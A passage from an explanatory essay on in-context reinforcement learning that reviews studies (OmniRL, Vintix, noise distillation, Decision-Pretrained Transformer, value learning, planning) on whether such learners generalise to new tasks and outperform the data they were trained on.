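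Each task is a hidden list of eight numbers, $w$. A transformer receives up to 16 examples, each consisting of eight random inputs $x$ and a label $y = w \cdot x + \text{noise}$, and predicts each label from the examples before it. The researchers drew $M$ lists from a bell curve, trained the transformer on only those $M$ tasks, and then tested it on newly drawn lists.

A network that only recognises tasks would estimate $w$ as a weighted average of the lists it trained on:

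$$\hat{w} = \sum_{i=1}^{M} p_i\, w_i, \qquad p_i \propto \exp\Bigl(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_{j}(y_j - w_i \cdot x_j)^2\Bigr),$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise, 0.25 in most of the experiments. The weight $p_i$ is large when training task $i$ fits the examples well. A network that works out $w$ from the examples, without relying on particular training tasks, would instead use ridge regression:

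$$\hat{w} = (X^{\top}X + \sigma^2 I)^{-1}X^{\top}y,$$

where $X$ holds the inputs, $y$ the labels, and $I$ is the identity matrix. This is the best possible method for lists drawn from the whole bell curve.

The two methods can differ a lot. Suppose $w$ is a single number, training included only the values 1 and 3, the new task has the value 5, and every example is $x = 1$, $y = 5$. The recogniser predicts 3 after one example and still predicts 3 after a thousand, because no other training value fits better. Ridge regression predicts 4 after one example and 4.7 after four, and gets closer to 5 with more examples.

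With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer behaved like the recogniser and did badly on new tasks. With more tasks it moved towards ridge regression, and it needed far fewer tasks to get there than the recogniser's own formula would have. Training on more examples of each task, without adding tasks, made the transformer more like the recogniser if the number of tasks was below a threshold of between 16,384 and 32,768. Above that threshold, the extra examples made it more like ridge regression, even though it was still training on the same finite set of tasks.

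The transformer's success on new tasks is surprising because, for any finite set of training tasks, the recogniser has the lowest possible training loss. The formula that Ma and colleagues derived for algorithm distillation has the same form, so a network that minimised its loss perfectly would only mix the behaviour suited to its training tasks. The transformer learned new tasks well because it did not fully minimise its loss. Raventós and colleagues found that it also beat a recogniser whose memory of the training tasks was blurred by whatever amount worked best on new tasks, which suggests that the transformer was not just a recogniser with a blurry memory of too many tasks.

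The threshold depends on the network and on the problem. A smaller transformer crossed it between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks. Making that transformer deeper or wider raised its threshold, perhaps because a larger network can memorise more tasks. Lengthening the hidden lists from eight numbers to 16 and then 32 only about doubled the threshold each time, from roughly 16,000 to 33,000 and then 66,000. The range of possible tasks grows exponentially with the length of the list, so the network did not need training tasks close to every task it might meet.

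That counts against the strictest version of premise 2, but only within one family of tasks. Each test task is a linear rule drawn from the same normal distribution as the training tasks, although Raventós and colleagues call the test tasks fundamentally new. A transformer that has crossed the threshold can learn any such rule, but this is little evidence about whether it could learn a nonlinear one.

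### Randomly generated worlds

Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025) found something similar in reinforcement learning, in *Towards Large-Scale In-Context Reinforcement Learning by Meta-Training in Randomized Worlds*. They wrote a program that generates small artificial worlds, each with numbered states and up to five actions. The program sets at random where each action tends to lead and what reward it brings. It also makes the most valuable states exponentially hard to reach by random moves, so a learner has to explore systematically.

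The network, OmniRL, reads histories of seven kinds of behaviour, including greedy play, Q-learning (a classic algorithm that estimates the value of each action in each state) and optimal play. At every step it has to predict the best action rather than copy a learning algorithm. The researchers can calculate the best action because they know the rules of each world.

To measure the effect of variety, four networks were trained on 128,000 histories each, with each network's histories drawn from a different number of 16-state worlds. The table shows how much each network's prediction error fell from its value with an empty context to its lowest value later in the context.

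| Training worlds | Reduction on familiar worlds | Reduction on new worlds | Steps needed for an 80% reduction on new worlds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | More than 81.0% | 17.9% | Never reached |
| 1,000 | More than 65.4% | 38.0% | Never reached |
| 10,000 | At least 86.6% | 84.4% | 3,900 |
| 128,000 | At least 84.5% | At least 84.8% | 5,100 |

The network trained on 100 worlds improved a lot on those worlds and very little on others, while the one trained on 10,000 did almost equally well on both. Training for longer did not make up for having fewer worlds. The network with 100 worlds did best on new ones after 2,000 training updates, and the one with 1,000 worlds after 14,000. After that, both got worse on new worlds while still improving on familiar ones. The regression networks below their threshold also moved towards the general method at first and then away from it.

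The more general networks were also slower. On familiar worlds, the network trained on 100 of them needed only 880 steps to cut its error by 80%, compared with 5,200 for the network trained on 128,000. Recognising a familiar world is quicker than learning one, and a network trained on 128,000 worlds can hardly rely on recognising them. Wang and colleagues therefore think researchers should judge in-context learners by how they perform at the end of a long context, because a short test can favour the less general learner. This also links premise 2 to premise 1, since a learner with a short context may not have time to benefit from varied training.

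### OmniRL beside ordinary reinforcement learning

The researchers trained the full version of OmniRL on 512,000 histories of 12,000 steps each, from worlds with 16 to 128 states. They fixed its weights and compared it with two ordinary algorithms that learned each task from scratch: Q-learning with an exploration bonus, and PPO, a widely used method that trains a neural network. They tuned both separately for each kind of task.

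In the next table, 0% is the score of random play and 100% is the score of the best possible policy. The numbers in brackets show how many steps each learner needed to get within 1% of its own best score.

| Task | Q-learning | PPO | OmniRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| New random worlds, 16 states | 92.0% (297,000) | 90.6% (476,000) | 95.3% (2,000) |
| New random worlds, 128 states | 73.2% (1.8 million) | 49.0% (1.3 million) | 80.2% (36,300) |
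| Bandit with five arms | 92.1% (100) | 95.6% (1,200) | 82.5% (103) |
| Walking along a cliff | 100% (3,100) | 95.9% (99,300) | 100% (3,000) |
| Crossing a frozen lake | 95.3% (23,600) | 96.8% (18,200) | 99.8% (300) |
| Crossing a slippery frozen lake | 96% (208,000) | 95.6% (73,600) | 79.5% (7,700) |
| Swinging up a pendulum | 90.2% (2.0 million) | 98.3% (186,000) | 73.4% (33,000) |
| Dark Room, 10 by 10 | 89% (31,100) | 92.3% (15,700) | 91.7% (2,800) |

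OmniRL had never trained on the last six tasks, but it learned all of them to some degree, and most of them in far fewer steps than the ordinary algorithms. Its final scores were best on new worlds from its own generator and generally weaker elsewhere. Both ordinary algorithms ended up well ahead of it on the slippery lake and the pendulum. Its speed depended on 6 billion steps of training data, which would have been enough for Q-learning to learn about 20,000 of the 16-state worlds from scratch.

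The kind of variety mattered too. Wang and colleagues trained another version on worlds from an older generator, Garnet, in which good states are easier to reach by chance. This version scored 99.0% on new Garnet worlds with 16 states, but only 31.3% on the slippery lake and 0% on the pendulum.

These results partly answer Marks. A network that had never trained on Dark Room learned it in context, so it can't have been relying on a rule that works only there. However, he asked for a network trained on a narrow set of tasks to learn a different kind of task. OmniRL trained on a very broad set, and its task generator could, in principle, have produced tasks similar to those it was tested on. The researchers also had to adapt tasks to suit OmniRL. Every task had to fit into 128 states and five actions, so they divided the pendulum's continuous motion into 60 classes by hand. OmniRL also worked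 well only if they adjusted the rewards suitably.

*ICR-RL* avoids the restriction to discrete states by using a regression network that has never trained on reinforcement learning. The designers supplied the procedure that turns reinforcement learning into regression, so the network still does the kind of task it trained on.

OmniRL also makes premise 2 less reassuring. Developers who train a network on 100 tasks they chose have some idea of what it will be able to learn, but when a program generates hundreds of thousands of tasks, nobody has looked at most of them, and the limit on the learner is the range of tasks the program can generate. This is harmless for worlds with 128 states, but a generator of realistic computer tasks could set a much looser limit.

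### Vintix

Generating varied tasks is harder in robotics, where each one may need its own simulator, reward and expert controller. *Vintix* (Polubarov, Lyubaykin and colleagues, 2025) applied algorithm distillation to 87 such tasks, which involved walking and balancing, moving objects with a robot arm, handling them with two robotic hands, or running a simulated industrial plant. Its network had 300 million weights and a context of 8,192 steps.

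Recording real learning histories for all these tasks would have been expensive, so the researchers made artificial ones. They took a demonstrator for each task and mixed random noise into its actions:

$$a = (1 - \varepsilon)\,\pi_D(s) + \varepsilon\, u,$$

where $\pi_D(s)$ is the demonstrator's action in state $s$ and $u$ is a random action. Over each record $\varepsilon$ falls from 1 to 0, so the behaviour changes gradually from random to expert. The record looks like learning, although the demonstrator never changed. It may therefore be a poor source of lessons about exploration, since the early actions are just noise and do not search for anything.

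Vintix started with an empty context, improved over successive episodes on its training tasks, and nearly matched the demonstrators' performance. It did almost as well when the researchers changed gravity by 10%, made the surrounding fluid thicker, or ran the industrial plant at settings outside the training range, though it sometimes adapted more slowly or performed slightly worse in the end.

Vintix did badly on new tasks. On a scale where 0% is random play and 100% is the demonstrator's score, it scored 47% at unlocking a door with the robot arm and 31% at opening a door inwards with the robotic hands. It was no better than random at picking an object out of a bin, and worse than random at handling a kettle. Polubarov and colleagues concluded that Vintix could not yet handle significantly new tasks. They were not surprised, because earlier researchers had used many more training tasks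 even for toy problems.

### Vintix II with and without demonstrations

For Vintix II, Polubarov and colleagues increased the network to 928 million weights and the training set to 209 tasks in ten domains. They also replaced algorithm distillation with a method closer to OmniRL's, in which the network reads an unordered set of transitions from a task and predicts what the demonstrator would do next, even if the transitions came from much worse play.

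The network was tested in two ways on 46 held-out tasks. In the prompted runs, the context held up to 2,500 transitions of expert play on the new task and stayed fixed during the test. In the other runs, the context started empty and the network had to learn from its own trials. Only the second tests in-context reinforcement learning, because in the first an expert has already solved the task and the network mainly has to copy the expert.

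The paper reports that the prompted runs scored 102% of the demonstrators' level overall in driving, 100% in controlling aircraft, cables and physical systems, 92% in managing the climate of buildings, and 78% in managing their energy supply. The table below gives the median task score for each of the ten domains, with the lowest and highest in brackets. These medians do not exactly match the overall scores because the paper rounds the task scores to the nearest 10% and averages them differently for its overall figures.

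| Domain | What is new in the test tasks | Tasks | Prompted with expert play | Empty context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaDrive (driving) | Road layouts | 4 | 100% (70 to 110) | 100% (90 to 100) |
| ControlGym (physical systems) | An aircraft, a cable and an equation | 3 | 100% (all 100) | 100% (−450 to 100) |
| Industrial-Benchmark (a plant) | Higher settings | 5 | 100% (80 to 100) | 100% (all 100) |
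| MuJoCo (walking and balancing) | Gravity and viscosity | 11 | 100% (60 to 100) | 100% (80 to 100) |
| SinerGym (indoor climate) | Weather | 11 | 100% (70 to 120) | 90% (−10 to 120) |
| CityLearn (energy supply) | Months of the year | 4 | 80% (all 80) | 80% (all 80) |
| Meta-World (robot arm) | Kinds of manipulation | 5 | 90% (0 to 100) | 10% (0 to 60) |
| Kinetix (2D physics puzzles) | Puzzles | 6 | 30% (−10 to 100) | 25% (0 to 100) |
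| HumEnv (humanoid body) | Poses and movements | 3 | 10% (0 to 20) | 10% (0 to 20) |
| Bi-DexHands (two robotic hands) | Kinds of manipulation | 5 | 0% (−120 to 30) | 0% (−130 to 30) |

The tasks in the MuJoCo row are altered versions of training tasks and are not among the 46. The Bi-DexHands row includes one task scored as 0 because the network could not attempt it. Vintix II has separate input and output modules for each format of observations and actions, and no training task shared that task's format. No amount of experience in context would have helped, so this is the strictest case of premise 2.

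The best results come from domains where the test tasks differ least from the training tasks. In one, the network was tested on controlling a building in mixed weather after training on the same building in hot and cool weather. In four domains, the network performed close to the demonstrators' level from the first episode on its training tasks. A high score from an empty context may therefore reflect behaviour learned in training rather than much learning in context.

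Kinetix and Bi-DexHands provide the clearest evidence for premise 2, because the network matched the demonstrators on most training tasks there but failed at most new ones. HumEnv is a weaker example. When the network started with an empty context, it reached only about a third of the demonstrators' level on a typical training task, so it had acquired little ability that could fail to carry over to new tasks.

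Demonstrations made the largest difference in Meta-World. With expert demonstrations in its context, the network scored between 90% and 100% at locking a door, unlocking one and inserting an object by hand. Without them, it scored 60%, 20% and 10%. In ControlGym, demonstrations raised its score on a task based on the Schrödinger equation from far below random to 100%. So the network could produce suitable actions for these tasks, but could not discover them by trial and error. Polubarov and colleagues conclude that such models are good at using what their context contains but still limited at exploring.

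The network performed much better when only the position of the goal was new, as in Dark Room. On the 45 kinds of Meta-World manipulation it had trained on, it scored 85% with goals in new positions, starting from an empty context.

### What more tasks have bought

Both versions of Vintix have scores from an empty context on four of the same new tasks, so we can compare the scores to see whether the larger training set helped.

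| New task | Vintix, 87 training tasks | Vintix II, 209 training tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Unlocking a door (robot arm) | 47% | 20% |
| Picking from a bin (robot arm) | Random level | 0% |
| Opening a door inwards (robotic hands) | 31% | 30% |
| Handling a kettle (robotic hands) | Below random | −100% |

Vintix II did no better on any of them. The comparison isn't quite fair for the robot arm, because Vintix II trained with far fewer goal positions, which made its test harder. The training method also changed between the two versions. But all 122 additional training tasks came from six new domains, so both versions trained on the same number of robot-arm tasks (45) and robotic-hand tasks (15). Training on tasks such as driving and heating buildings apparently did little to help the network learn to handle a kettle by trial and error.

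With demonstrations, by contrast, Vintix II beat Vintix by 63 percentage points on the new robot-arm tasks and by 17 on the new robotic-hand tasks. The new method, the larger network and the additional tasks could each have contributed to the improvement, but the researchers did not test them separately.

Training on more tasks has therefore widened the range of tasks the learners can handle, but their scores are mostly near or below the demonstrators'. Even in the prompted runs, Vintix II scored visibly above its demonstrator on only five of the 46 held-out tasks, by 10% or 20%. Four of those tasks involved heating and cooling buildings, where the demonstrators were ordinary trained networks with room for improvement.

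Polubarov and colleagues think their training set is much too small. It contains less than one transition for each weight in the network, whereas research on language models suggests about 20 tokens per weight. By that standard they would need about 19 billion transitions, or 26 times as many as they have. The rule may not carry over to robotics, and the experiments with regression and OmniRL suggest that more data from the same tasks could make a network worse at learning new ones. In those experiments, general learning appeared only after thousands of different tasks, and often more than ten thousand. Their network, trained on 209 tasks, may be below a similar threshold. If so, its failures reflect the size of today's robotics benchmarks more than the limits of in-context learners.

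## Whether a learner can surpass what it was trained on

According to premise 3, an in-context learner rarely does better than what it learned to copy. "Better" could mean three things. The learner might need fewer steps than its source to reach the same return. It might reach a higher return than any behaviour in its training data. Or it might keep improving past the point where the data stop, as the source algorithm would have if it had kept running.

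Algorithm distillation has clearly surpassed its source algorithms only in learning speed. Laskin and colleagues' network learned faster than its source algorithms, but its final performance was slightly lower. Vintix II, which learned from fixed demonstrators, visibly outscored them on only five of 46 held-out tasks. Researchers have since found several ways to get higher scores than those in the training data, but usually by giving the network something to learn from besides recorded actions.

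### Speed and the friend's video game

Byrnes uses a video game to explain why speed is weak evidence. A friend spends an hour and 20 attempts on a boss (a powerful enemy at the end of a level), mostly trying to find its weak point. You watch, then beat the same boss in five minutes, on your second attempt. You are much faster only because your friend has already found the weak point. You have learned how to beat this boss, which is different from learning how to find a boss's weaknesses.

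A distilled network in Dark Room has a slightly harder task, because it still has to find a new goal. But it can skip the long period its source spent learning how to search the room.

Byrnes's test of cutting the training histories short, described earlier, is more demanding. Suppose a source algorithm's return climbs from 0 to 10 over 1,000 episodes, but the training histories stop at episode 400, when the return is 4. A copy passes the test if its return climbs towards 10 and fails if it levels off at about 4.

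A copy that levels off at 5 would be harder to interpret. Reinforcement learning algorithms take some random actions to explore, and these lower their returns. A copy could score more than 4 just by leaving them out. The test should therefore compare the copy's return with that of the source's policy at episode 400 when that policy always chooses its most probable action. Only a copy that scores higher than this has gone beyond what the source had learned.

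### The dispute over Kirsch's agents

Kirsch, Harrison and colleagues (2023), in *Towards General-Purpose In-Context Learning Agents*, trained transformers on the learning histories of PPO. They kept only some of the successive policies, for example every third one, so the agent in the training data improved in larger jumps. They also turned one task into many artificial ones by applying random linear transformations to the observations and actions. A network trained on such data has to work out from its context what the inputs mean and what the actions do, because a particular input doesn't always give, say, the angle of a joint.

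A reader offered this paper to Byrnes as a counterexample. In one of its graphs, which covers 31 episodes in a single environment, the transformer's return rises far above PPO's. Byrnes replied that PPO hardly improved during those episodes, so a model could not have learned to improve by imitating them. He guessed that the training data came from a much longer stretch of PPO's run than the graph shows.

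If Kirsch and colleagues kept every eighth policy, 31 episodes in the transformer's training data would cover about 250 episodes of PPO's learning. They describe the result as distilling an "accelerated PPO". The graph therefore shows that the transformer learned faster than PPO, but not whether it ever scored higher than the best play in its training data.

Byrnes finds it suspicious that papers in this field don't report his test, which needs only one environment. He thinks that if a copy had discovered a clever strategy its source never used, the researchers would have put it in the title. This is an argument from silence, but a fairly good one, because such a result would be much more impressive than the ones they report.

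*Towards General-Purpose In-Context Learning Agents* also makes a more ambitious claim, that the transformers learned in context to control simulated systems they had not trained on, including a robot arm that reaches for targets, a pole balanced on a cart, and a running robot called HalfCheetah. If so, the comparison with the friend no longer fits, because the friend never played these games. Byrnes doubts these results too, because the graphs don't show how well random actions would do and the PPO agents used for comparison performed badly. The reader still thought the transformers had learned something general, but was less confident. In a presentation of the work, Kirsch and colleagues called these results early. Even if the results are correct, they are mainly evidence about how widely the learner can apply what it has learned, since beating a weak PPO agent on a new task doesn't show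 that the learner can surpass a good one.

### Noise distillation

The largest reported gains over training data come from *Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning from Noise Distillation* (Zisman, Kurenkov and colleagues, 2024). Its method, which Vintix later adapted, replaces real learning histories with the play of a fixed demonstrator, with random actions mixed in less and less often. At each step, the agent takes a random action with probability $\varepsilon$ and otherwise takes the demonstrator's action. $\varepsilon$ starts at 1 and falls slightly after every action.

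When $\varepsilon$ fell to 0, the records ended in perfect play, and transformers trained on them learned to find new goals about as well as ones trained on real learning histories. In other experiments, Zisman and colleagues stopped lowering $\varepsilon$ before it reached 0, so the best play in the data earned only about 40% of the optimal return in Dark Room, and 50% in Dark Key-to-Door and Watermaze.

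On new tasks, the transformers earned much higher average returns than the best policy in the data. They averaged 14.08 versus 6.36 in Dark Room (a 120% gain), 1.74 versus 1.0 in Dark Key-to-Door (74%), and 0.92 versus 0.52 in Watermaze (76%).

The agent in these records was never learning, although the result looks like a pass on Byrnes's test. The records stop when the agent is less than halfway to optimal play, and the copy keeps improving past that point. But in the two grid worlds, the agent was a program that had the goal's location and moved there. It played badly only because the researchers replaced some of its moves with random ones.

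### How much of the gain is noise removal

In Dark Room, half of the moves were still random at the end of the records. There are five actions, so a random move matches the demonstrator's choice one time in five. The demonstrator's action therefore appears with probability

$$(1 - \varepsilon) + \frac{\varepsilon}{5} = 0.5 + \frac{0.5}{5} = 0.6,$$

and each of the other four appears with probability 0.1. The right move is six times as common as any other, even in play that earns only 40% of the optimal return. The return falls so far because mistakes are costly. An agent that steps off the goal at random misses the reward for that step, and may need several more attempts to get back.

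The same calculation for all three environments gives the following shares.

| Environment | Actions | Random moves at the end | Demonstrator's action | Each other action | Best return in the data | Transformer's return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dark Room | 5 | 50% | 60% | 10% | 6.36 | 14.08 |
| Dark Key-to-Door | 5 | 75% | 40% | 15% | 1.0 | 1.74 |
| Watermaze | 8 | 70% | 39% | 9% | 0.52 | 0.92 |

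A network that predicts these probabilities perfectly will play as badly as the noisy demonstrator if it samples its moves from them, but like the demonstrator without the noise if it always takes the most probable move. The transformers' scores are much closer to those of the noise-free demonstrator. In Dark Room, an agent that knew the goal would earn an average of about 16.5 over all 81 cells, so 14.08 is roughly 85% of what is possible.

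In the grid worlds, removing noise can explain the transformer's entire gain over the data, because the demonstrator was a program that followed the best route apart from the noise. In Watermaze, the demonstrators were trained PPO agents, which can have faults other than noise. But if 0.52 was half of what they earned without noise, they would have earned about 1.04, still more than the transformer did.

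The transformers still learned in context where to go. The demonstrators knew where the goals were, while the transformers had to find them by trial and error, and ordinary imitation of the same demonstrators failed on new goals. The transformers outperformed the demonstrators because they made fewer random moves on the way.

To make the demonstrator more realistic, Zisman and colleagues trained a separate network to imitate the half-optimal noisy play and used it as the demonstrator. The results were about the same. This only partly answers the objection, because the imitating network had also learned from a program that knew the goal, so its mistakes were probably still scattered around the right move.

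Removing noise can still make a learner more accurate than any of the people it imitates. If 100 people work through the same sums and each occasionally makes a different mistake, the most common answer to each sum may well be right, even though none of the people is reliable. But if most of them share a misconception, the most common answer will be wrong, and imitating them won't correct it.

The method can also handle only so much noise. In Dark Key-to-Door, Zisman and colleagues lowered the best play in the data from 50% of the optimal return to 30% and then 15%. At 30% the transformer still beat the demonstrator but had trouble finding the door, and at 15% it failed to learn the task. They suggest the data contained too few examples of an agent reaching the door. The demonstrator's move is still the most common in principle, but it is harder to identify when it is only slightly more common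 than the others.

The pace of the apparent learning also mattered. With the amount of data held fixed, the best results came from lowering the noise over 2,000 episodes. The agent in the records may have explored too little when the noise fell over 200 episodes, and it improved so slowly over 4,000 or 10,000 that the transformer had trouble detecting the change.

Noisy demonstrations are sometimes a poor substitute for real learning histories. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Context Value Informed In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, compared the two on six kinds of Minigrid task, in which an agent crosses rooms full of obstacles or unlocks doors. On four of them, noise distillation, which uses the demonstrations, had an average return between 0.04 and 0.22, while algorithm distillation, which uses the histories, had between 0.87 and 0.94. On the other two, which involve crossing lava,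 the methods had nearly equal returns. A demonstrator who makes random moves may not show the kind of searching that the four harder tasks need, but the comparison doesn't establish the reason.

### Small cases of continued improvement

Some networks do keep improving for more steps than their training data covered. One reader of Byrnes's argument trained a small recurrent network to imitate UCB, the rule for choosing among slot-machine levers, over 50 pulls, and reported that the network kept learning until the 100th pull. The one-layer transformer of Huang and colleagues, described earlier, also continued gradient descent for more steps than its training had included.

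In both cases the network has to learn a short rule that works the same way at every step. UCB keeps a count and an average for each lever, and gradient descent on a regression problem repeats one formula. A network that has learned the rule can keep applying it. PPO and DQN also repeat a fixed rule, but theirs updates all the weights of another network. These results show that an imitator can learn how to improve when the method is simple, but they don't show that it can when the source is a large learning algorithm, which is the case Byrnes has in mind.

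### Optimal actions as labels

Researchers who want a learner to outdo its data can change what it learns to predict. The Decision-Pretrained Transformer, which Lee, Xie and colleagues introduced in *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2023), separates the behaviour in the context from the behaviour the network imitates. Each training example contains a set of recorded steps from some task, which may come from random play, and a new situation in the same task. The network has to predict the best action in that situation. The loss for one example is

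$$-\log \pi_\theta(a^* \mid s, D),$$

where $D$ is the set of recorded steps, $s$ the new situation and $a^*$ the best action.

Several tasks are usually consistent with the steps in $D$. A network that minimised this loss perfectly would weight them by their probability:

$$\pi(a \mid s, D) = \sum_{M} P(M \mid D)\, \pi^{\text{best}}_{M}(a \mid s),$$

where $\pi^{\text{best}}_{M}$ is the best policy for task $M$. This resembles the formula Ma and colleagues derived for algorithm distillation, but with the best policy for each task in place of the source algorithm.

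Acting on these probabilities amounts to a known method called posterior sampling. As *Learning in Context, Guided by Choice* (2026) describes it, the network uses the context to estimate how likely each task is, draws one task at random according to those probabilities, and follows the best policy for that task. It does this implicitly, without producing a list of tasks.

In the hypothetical Dark Room run, the first episode ruled out 12 cells and left 69. A posterior-sampling learner would pick one of the 69, go there as if it were sure the goal was there, and rule out the cells it visited if it found no reward. Once it finds a reward, only one cell is possible, so it goes there every time. It explores a lot at first and less as it learns, although none of its training labels shows an agent exploring.

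Laskin and colleagues' training on expert play mostly failed, but this method works because its contexts come from many kinds of play, including random play, and not only from experts who already know the goal.

Lee and colleagues proved that their method can learn faster than the algorithms that generated its data. The network can also play far better than the agents in its contexts, which may have moved at random. But it can't play better than its labels, which give the optimal action for every training task, so someone must already know those actions. The designers of Dark Room can supply them because they know where they put the goal, but nobody can supply them for an unsolved problem. Son and colleagues compared several in-context learners but tested Lee's method only on grid worlds, because it needs optimal labels.

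### Giving good actions more weight

The Decision Importance Transformer, from Dong, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning From Suboptimal Historical Data*, needs no optimal labels. It imitates the actions in ordinary records, but gives more weight to those that turned out well. The loss is

$$L = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\exp\!\left(\frac{A(s,a)}{\eta}\right)\log \pi_\theta(a \mid s, D)\right].$$

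Here $A(s,a)$ is the advantage of action $a$, which is how much more future reward it brings than the demonstrator would usually get from situation $s$. The number $\eta$ controls how strongly the advantage affects the weight.

This can correct a mistake that noise removal can't. Suppose a demonstrator turns left at a junction 80% of the time and right 20% of the time, and turning right is much better. Let the advantage be −0.5 for left and 2 for right, with $\eta = 1$. The weights are $e^{-0.5} \approx 0.61$ and $e^{2} \approx 7.39$, so the best policy under this loss turns right with probability

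$$\frac{0.2 \times 7.39}{0.2 \times 7.39 + 0.8 \times 0.61} \approx 0.75.$$

A learner that always copied the most common action would turn left every time. But if the demonstrator had never turned right, no weight could have helped, because the records would contain no right turns to imitate.

The records don't include the advantages, so Dong and colleagues train two more transformers to estimate them. One estimates the future reward from a situation, and the other estimates the future reward after taking a particular action in that situation. The advantage is the second estimate minus the first. Both transformers train on records from many tasks, since a few episodes from one task would give unreliable estimates.

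In one version of Dark Room, a 10-by-10 grid with 100-step episodes, the training data averaged less than 30% of the optimal reward. On 20 new goals, the network initially performed worse than both algorithm distillation and the Decision-Pretrained Transformer, but overtook them within 40 episodes. It also consistently outperformed algorithm distillation in two robot-control environments.

The Dark Room data mixed optimal moves with random ones, so noise removal could again explain part of the result. However, the same kind of network performed badly when trained on the same data without the weights, so the information about rewards contributed a lot.

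The method needs recorded rewards and demonstrators who are at least reasonably good. Dong and colleagues think it highly unlikely that a learner could work out nearly optimal actions from random play alone.

### Learning values instead of actions

Lin, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Data to Strong Policy*, come close to doing exactly that in a small environment. Their network does not imitate actions at all. It learns to estimate the value of each action, meaning the total future reward if the agent takes that action and then acts as well as possible. For each recorded step, the target is

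$$y_t = r_t + \max_{a'} Q_\theta(s_{t+1}, a', D_t),$$

where $r_t$ is the reward that followed, $s_{t+1}$ the next situation, $D_t$ the history so far, and $Q_\theta$ the network's own estimate of an action's value. Training reduces the squared difference between this target and the network's estimate for the action the agent took. When the finished network is in use, it picks the action with the highest estimated value.

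The maximum in the formula lets the network combine pieces of different records. Suppose one record goes from a doorway to a staircase and then wanders off, while another starts at the staircase and reaches the goal. Neither goes from the doorway to the goal, so an imitator has no complete route to copy. Value learning first assigns a high value to the move from the staircase towards the goal. It then assigns a high value to the move from the doorway as well, because that move leads to the staircase.

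In Dark Room, a network trained on random play earned an average reward of 14.46. When Lin and colleagues removed the history from its input, it earned 0.38, so it was using its context to find the goal. When they replaced the formula's estimate of future reward with the reward the agent in the data later collected, it earned 9.33. This suggests that combining pieces of experience helped, although the reported margins of error don't cover differences between training runs.

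This is better evidence against premise 3 than noise distillation is. In random play, every action is equally common in every situation, so the most common action doesn't indicate where to go. The network had to learn that from rewards, and the policy it learned appears nowhere in its data.

But random play has to include the right moves often enough. In a small room, an agent that wanders at random soon visits most of the cells. If a task required one exact sequence of 20 moves with five options each, random play would succeed about once in 95 trillion episodes. Lin and colleagues' theory therefore requires the data to cover whatever an optimal agent would do. The network can also overestimate the value of actions that the data rarely or never contain, a problem that their training method reduces but does not eliminate.

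Value learning also needs rewards to be common enough. It usually beat imitation in these small environments, with the main exception being Dark Key-to-Door with expert data, where rewards are very sparse. In harder environments, its advantage was smaller or less certain. In a simulated kitchen, where an expert scores 100, the value learner scored 13.2 and the imitator 10.8. In a maze, the value learner succeeded 36% of the time and the imitator 27%. These averages leave out evaluations in which a network scored nothing, so they are a poor guide to how reliable either method is. On school maths problems, an adapted version of value learning improved on imitation by an average of 1.8%.

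Zhang and colleagues use values more modestly. They noticed that after one unlucky episode, a network trained by algorithm distillation often did worse for several more. Their network still imitates PPO's actions, but it also predicts how well it will do given its context and writes that prediction back into the context, which could keep it from overreacting to one bad result. In a door-unlocking task, the share of episodes in which the return fell by at least 5% dropped from 4.9% to 0.2%, and the average return rose from 0.940 to 0.966.

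Training required knowing how good each saved version of PPO was, which took 400,000 extra steps for each kind of task. This information makes the imitation more stable but does not improve the actions the network imitates.

In both value learning and the weighted imitation of Dong and colleagues, much of the improvement over the data happens during outer training. Gradient descent uses the recorded rewards to find a better policy for each kind of history and stores the result in the weights. The network then learns in context which task it faces and acts accordingly. These methods count against premise 3 but fit premise 4 well, because much of the improvement comes from a process that developers direct.

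### Planning with a learned model

In Son and colleagues' method, more of the improvement happens while the network is in use. They start from a weakness of algorithm distillation, which is that a network imitating PPO also learns to improve slowly. PPO is designed to change its policy a little at a time, so it may go on making poor moves for many episodes after finding a reward.

One solution is to train the transformer to predict the consequences of actions as well as the actions themselves. It learns from the same histories to predict the next observation, the immediate reward and the total reward for the rest of the episode. The result of turning left doesn't depend on whether turning left was a good choice, so these predictions aren't limited by how slowly PPO learns.

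To choose an action, the network proposes several and predicts the result of each. In the grid worlds, it repeats this from each predicted situation, keeps the ten most promising sequences at each stage, and takes the first action of the best one. In the robot tasks, it looks only one action ahead and chooses among ten proposals. It then observes the real result and plans again. In Dark Room, a single reward in the context could be enough for the network to predict that returning to the rewarded cell will be rewarded again, and it can go there at once even if PPO would have taken many episodes to settle on that route.

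The method needs no labels beyond the ordinary learning histories, but it takes more computation for every action. It also depends on accurate predictions, which improved as the context grew longer. A network that was trained to make the predictions but didn't use them for planning did about as well as the ordinary imitators, so the gain came from the planning.

The next table gives success rates on five robot-arm tasks from Meta-World, each tested with objects and goals in new positions. IDT is an imitator that makes high-level decisions, each guiding several actions. SAC is another standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Son and colleagues used it to see how much the choice of source algorithm mattered.

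| Task | IDT, PPO source | With planning, PPO source | IDT, SAC source | With planning, SAC source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | 100% | 100% | 85% | 85% |
| Push | 94% | 100% | 65% | 69% |
| Pick and place | 95% | 100% | 17% | 20% |
| Sweep | 96% | 100% | 4% | 3% |
| Insert a peg | 76% | 87% | 1% | 3% |
| Average | 92.2% | 97.4% | 34.4% | 36.0% |

Planning raised the average by 5.2 percentage points with PPO as the source and by 1.6 with SAC. Switching the source from PPO to SAC lowered the average by about 60 points, with or without planning. This drop is evidence that the copies depended heavily on the quality of what they copied. It is not evidence that SAC is a bad algorithm in general, because Son and colleagues had not tuned it for these tasks.

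One likely reason is that in the robot tasks, the planner only considers actions that the imitating part of the network proposes. If the source rarely made the right kind of movement, ten proposals may not include it, and even perfect predictions would only identify the best of ten bad options. Poor histories may also contain too few successes for the network to learn what leads to success. A learner that had picked up a general ability to improve should have made up at least some of the difference through its own trials, but the copies of SAC made up almost none of it on sweeping and inserting a peg.

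## Learners that had no algorithm to copy

Premise 3 compares a learner with what it copied, so it can't apply to a learner that copied nothing. A network trained on reward, like RL², has no recorded agent to be weaker than, and neither does a network trained on artificial problems whose right answers the researchers already know. Such learners may still be weak, but any weakness must have another cause.

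If we leave out the usual discounting of later rewards, training on reward looks for the weights $\theta$ that maximise

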